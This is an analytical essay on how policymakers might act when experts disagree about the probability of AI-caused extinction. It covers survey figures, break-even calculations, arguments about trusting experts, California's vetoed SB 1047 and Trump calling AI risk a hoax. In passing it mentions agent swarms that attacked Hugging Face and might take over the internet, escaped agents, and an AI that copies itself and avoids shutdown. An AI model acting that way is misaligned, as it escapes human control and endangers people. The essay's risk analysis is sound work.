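AI experts clearly disagree on the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but about three quarters of respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey put it at 1% or more. The quartiles were 1%, 10% and 25%, which the commentator Richard Hanania (2026) cites in concluding that "the field can't agree on anything". Even a 1% risk of disaster would not be considered negligible in other settings. For example, a regulator would ground an airline if one in a hundred of its flights crashed.

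This agreement has limits. Some respondents who wrote 1% may have meant something far smaller, and researchers who find the subject absurd may not have replied. Superforecasters are much less worried. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave estimates so low that they are indistinguishable from zero on the published graph. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38% risk is still an expected loss of about 30 million lives.

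Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and sees "zero chance" that AI will end the world by 2030, according to an opinion column in the Financial Express. His second claim only covers the years up to 2030, so a researcher who expects serious danger in the 2040s could agree with it.

### When disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%. If the probability of catastrophe is *p* and the loss would be *L* units, the measure saves *p* × *L*/10 units on average, so it is worth its cost when *p* is greater than 10/*L*. That threshold is 10% for a loss of 100 units and 0.1% for a loss of 10,000 units.

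The table applies both cases to the panel of five researchers used earlier to compare averages.

| Researcher's estimate | Expected saving if the loss is 100 | Expected saving if the loss is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 100 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 250 |
| 90% | 9 | 900 |

With the smaller loss, two researchers should support the measure, two should oppose it, and the one at 10% should be indifferent. The result for the panel as a whole also depends on the method of averaging. The mean is 25%, which is high enough to justify the measure, the median is 10%, which is the break-even point, and the geometric mean of odds is about 5%, which is too low.

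With the larger loss, four of the five researchers should support the measure, even though their estimates range from 1% to 90%. Only the one at 0.01% should object. All three averages are far above the threshold. If the loss were a million units, the threshold would fall to 0.001% and all five should agree.

Disagreement therefore matters only when some estimates are above the threshold and others are below it. One of Hanania's readers commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for very similar policies. That is right if the loss is 10,000 units, but if the loss is 100, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions.

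A risk modeller who commented on a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommends setting the thresholds before estimating any probability, since the estimate matters only for particular decisions. This order also makes it harder for people to choose a threshold that suits the policy they already prefer.

### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best defence of waiting in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government must justify limits on people's freedom to them, and that nobody can properly justify any particular probability of AI catastrophe. They do not ask for a consensus among experts.

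An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, but no earlier event resembles extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a catastrophic impact, because they have recorded thousands of small ones and can calculate how often larger ones should occur. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI, so estimates of its risk rest on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters'.

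Forecasters' track records do not solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that she reports 1% for any event less likely than that, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a probability 10,000 times too high. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her error affects only one forecast in a hundred and barely changes her score on those. Showing that she is the worse forecaster would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

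This is a good reason not to present 10% as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is low. The two authors also make confident claims of their own, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. Aryeh Englander objected on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary.

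Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a strong argument against banning a technology, but a weaker one against requiring developers to report safety tests, which restricts them very little. Bystanders can use the same principle against a company that builds a dangerous system, since the company exposes them to a risk based on its own controversial belief that the system is safe.

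Another weakness of survey answers as a guide to policy is that respondents may already assume that governments will act. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and engineers were confident of deflecting it, the probability of impact would be low, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be a terrible mistake. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that researchers can at least describe a future without climate policy. AI development without safety work is harder to describe, because making a system do what its users want is also part of making a good product.

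### The costs of precaution

The threshold rises with the cost of the measure. If the measure in the example cost 5 units, it would be worth taking only if the risk exceeded 50% for the smaller loss, or 0.5% for the larger one. AI researchers have no special knowledge of these costs, which depend on economics and politics.

Precaution also harms people. *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI*, an article from the Mercatus Center, uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a warning. It argues that American schools stayed closed far too long, partly because public-health experts, who put safety above everything else, often had the dominant voice. The article does not show that experts were behind every decision to keep schools closed, but it is right that someone has to weigh the safety gains against what children lost. The people harmed by delaying AI would be harder to identify, such as patients who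 would have benefited from a drug that researchers discovered too late.

Expected-loss reasoning can also justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. With a loss of a billion units, the example's threshold falls to one in 100 million. Some people use losses of that size because they count everyone who might live in the future. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

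However, a very large loss also magnifies any harm the measure does. If a restriction had even a small chance of making catastrophe more likely, perhaps by driving development to a more careless country, that chance would be multiplied by the same billion. The decision would then depend almost entirely on whether the measure reduces the risk. The example assumes it does so by a tenth, but nobody has measured such an effect for any AI policy.

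Measures that bring other benefits are the easiest to defend. If the measure also prevented 0.6 units of ordinary harm, such as cyberattacks by escaped agents, its net cost would be 0.4 and the threshold for the smaller loss would drop from 10% to 4%. If it prevented more than 1 unit of ordinary harm, it would be worth adopting even if the risk of catastrophe were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such policies, which help even when the risk is negligible. Englander accepts them but wants governments to check that they would also help if the risk is high.

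### Waiting to learn more

Waiting makes sense when it brings useful information. Suppose the possible loss is 100 units, the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 30%, and a measure costing 1 unit would cut that risk by a tenth. Acting now saves 1.5 units on average, for a net gain of 0.5. If researchers are certain to find out next year which figure is right, and the measure would work equally well then, a government that waits will act only if the risk is 30%. It then gains 2 units half the time, or 1 unit on average, which is twice the gain from acting now.

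This calculation assumes that no catastrophe happens in the meantime and that the measure will work just as well next year. If the delay halves the measure's effect, the average gain from waiting falls to 0.25, and acting now is better.

The experts show little sign of agreeing soon. The 2023 debate between sceptics and worried specialists left the two sides far apart, so governments that wait for a consensus may wait indefinitely. They would do better to name in advance the evidence that would make them act, such as an AI that copies itself and avoids being shut down.

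Delay may also be harmful. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet in 6–12 months, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He called this a worry rather than a prediction, and his company could benefit from rules that slow its rivals.

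### Disagreement as a sign of danger

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares draw almost the opposite conclusion from the experts' disagreement. They argue that engineers in a mature field do not normally disagree this much about how their own machines work. Yet Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun, with whom they shared the Turing Award for deep learning. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares say, practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic.

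Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a field is usually safer when it is immature. When physicists still disagreed about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, because a bomb requires detailed understanding. AI lacks this protection because developers can train systems to become more capable without understanding how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these developers to physicists who could grow ever larger bombs while still arguing about what makes them explode.

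The comparison is a good answer to anyone who finds the disagreement reassuring. It is weak evidence that catastrophe is likely, because experts would also disagree about a new technology that was harmless but poorly understood. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that disagreement does not prove their case. Disagreement should make people less sure that AI is safe, but also less sure of disaster, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider almost certain. They could reply that someone who doesn't understand chemistry can still predict that an alchemist will fail, but that reply relies on their separate argument that a safe result is very hard to achieve.

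### Whom a layperson should trust

Most people cannot judge the technical arguments themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
- how many other experts agree with each;
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications;
- their interests and biases;
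- their track records.

A layperson who cannot check the facts may still learn something from a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to assess the arguments for themselves, but both are experienced advocates, so Goldman's warning applies to readers who take that advice.

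Agreement counts only as far as experts think independently, so Goldman concludes that a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another. He would not advise a layperson to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists. The essay *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues for waiting on the similar grounds that experts share the same mental biases, which makes counting them a poor substitute for evidence. But this objection applies equally to the experts who see no danger.

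Qualifications do not settle the question either, since the three Turing Award winners are split. Even trusting just one of them is difficult. In 2024 Hinton estimated the chance at 10–20%, while Yudkowsky and Soares's page gives Hinton's personal estimate as over 50%. According to the Financial Express, when the BBC asked him in September 2026 whether the chance was above 10%, he seemed to think that was a reasonable estimate. These figures may cover different periods, but a layperson who wanted to adopt Hinton's view would not know which one to use.

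Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 review of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the AI debate, people on different sides have interests at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, while some venture capitalists say that companies calling for a slowdown are trying to protect their lead. Outside academics have less at stake, but they disagree with one another too. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is the hardest for an outsider to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers have such a bias, because many entered the field believing that AI would change the world.

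Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. An ordinary person in 2000 could not work out whether a solar eclipse would occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. An astronomer whose eclipse predictions keep coming true earns trust on predictions that nobody can check yet. Climate scientists can point to decades of warming that followed their forecasts. AI forecasters have a record only on AI progress, which many of them underestimated. That is a reason to discount confident claims that powerful AI is far away, but it is little evidence about whether powerful AI would be dangerous.

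Hanania's general rule of trusting the experts when they have a consensus works well for the question of what causes climate change but gives no answer on the risk from AI. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in a 2023 column published in the Star Tribune that the AI debate is mostly about people's starting assumptions, so it is not clear who the experts are. Economists who argue about the minimum wage at least have models and studies to compare.

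A voter can still judge a measure without deciding which expert is right, by asking whether it would be worthwhile across most of the experts' estimates. Someone who cannot choose between estimates of 1% and 25% can support any measure that is worthwhile if the risk is at least 0.1%, and can reasonably hesitate over one that is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 10%.

### California's vetoed bill

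In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and leading researchers argued on both sides. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024), developers would have had to assess their models' safety and determine that they did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, describes a more modest main duty, under which a company that spent $100 million on a model would have had to write, publish and follow a safety plan of its own choosing.

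Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, though he wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He did not mention disagreement among experts. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

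Newsom insisted, though, that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science" and guard against "demonstrable risks". These demands are hard to reconcile with his promise not to wait, because nobody can fully demonstrate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Applied strictly, they would postpone regulation longer than a demand for consensus would.

Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. Newsom had earlier worried that the bill would have a chilling effect on small developers, then objected that it left them out. Mowshowitz suspected that industry lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions explained the veto. If he is right, the experts' disagreement did not cause the veto but may have made it easier, because a politician can find a respected researcher on either side. Newsom appointed three advisers to help lead the state's work on AI safeguards,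 including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Mowshowitz took her role as a sign that the industry had won Newsom over.

Part of the dispute was about the kind of rule California needed. Newsom wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, while the bill's supporters wanted rules for the models themselves, arguing that nobody can control every use of a powerful model after its release. People can disagree about this even if they agree about the size of the danger, so a consensus on the probability of catastrophe might not have saved the bill.

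### Trump's two hoaxes

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower AI development, President Donald Trump said the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was a hoax. In a series of posts, he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and compared the fear of AI to "the Global Warming Scam" (Gulf News' *'I am the hoax buster'*). In another post, he claimed that the people warning about AI were the same people who had said climate change would destroy the world (Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'*).

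Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree about the cause of warming, while AI researchers are split over catastrophe, yet Trump used the same word to dismiss both warnings. If expert disagreement were the reason for dismissing a warning, he should have responded to the two differently. He is only one politician, but his example shows that a consensus on AI would not necessarily persuade those who now cite the lack of one. The experiments on consensus messages also found little effect on support for policy.

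Trump's own reasons were mainly economic and strategic. He said that opposition to AI and data centres pleased only China, and that AI would drive more growth than oil or the internet. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever demanded regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism of the companies, but by Goldman's test of interests it is a reason to take them more seriously, because people rarely exaggerate a danger when doing so would ruin them. The companies may, however, expect to survive regulation better than their competitors.

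House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a better argument. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that he said the public had "seen this movie before" and had repeatedly heard that everyone would be dead in ten years. Failed predictions are a fair reason to distrust the people who made them.

But Johnson's argument works only if the same people made both predictions, and they mostly did not. Hinton and Amodei are not known for climate forecasts. The climate consensus also never included a prediction that everyone would soon be dead, although Trump claimed in a later post that it did. The IPCC predicted warming, and the world warmed, although more slowly than the IPCC's first report projected.

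Trump added in the same post that nobody had died because of climate change. Truthout's *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* cites an estimate that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year over the past decade. Heat killed people before the planet warmed, so not all of those deaths are due to climate change. But the same research found that 84% of recent heatwave days would not have happened without climate change, so Trump's claim is false.

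Trump's policy is less dismissive of AI risk than his posts. According to the Washington State public affairs channel TVW, his administration has a voluntary arrangement under which AI developers let US intelligence agencies screen their most advanced models before release. The screening may be aimed at dangers such as cyberattacks rather than an AI takeover. It is also much less burdensome than a pause in development, so it could be worthwhile even for someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely.
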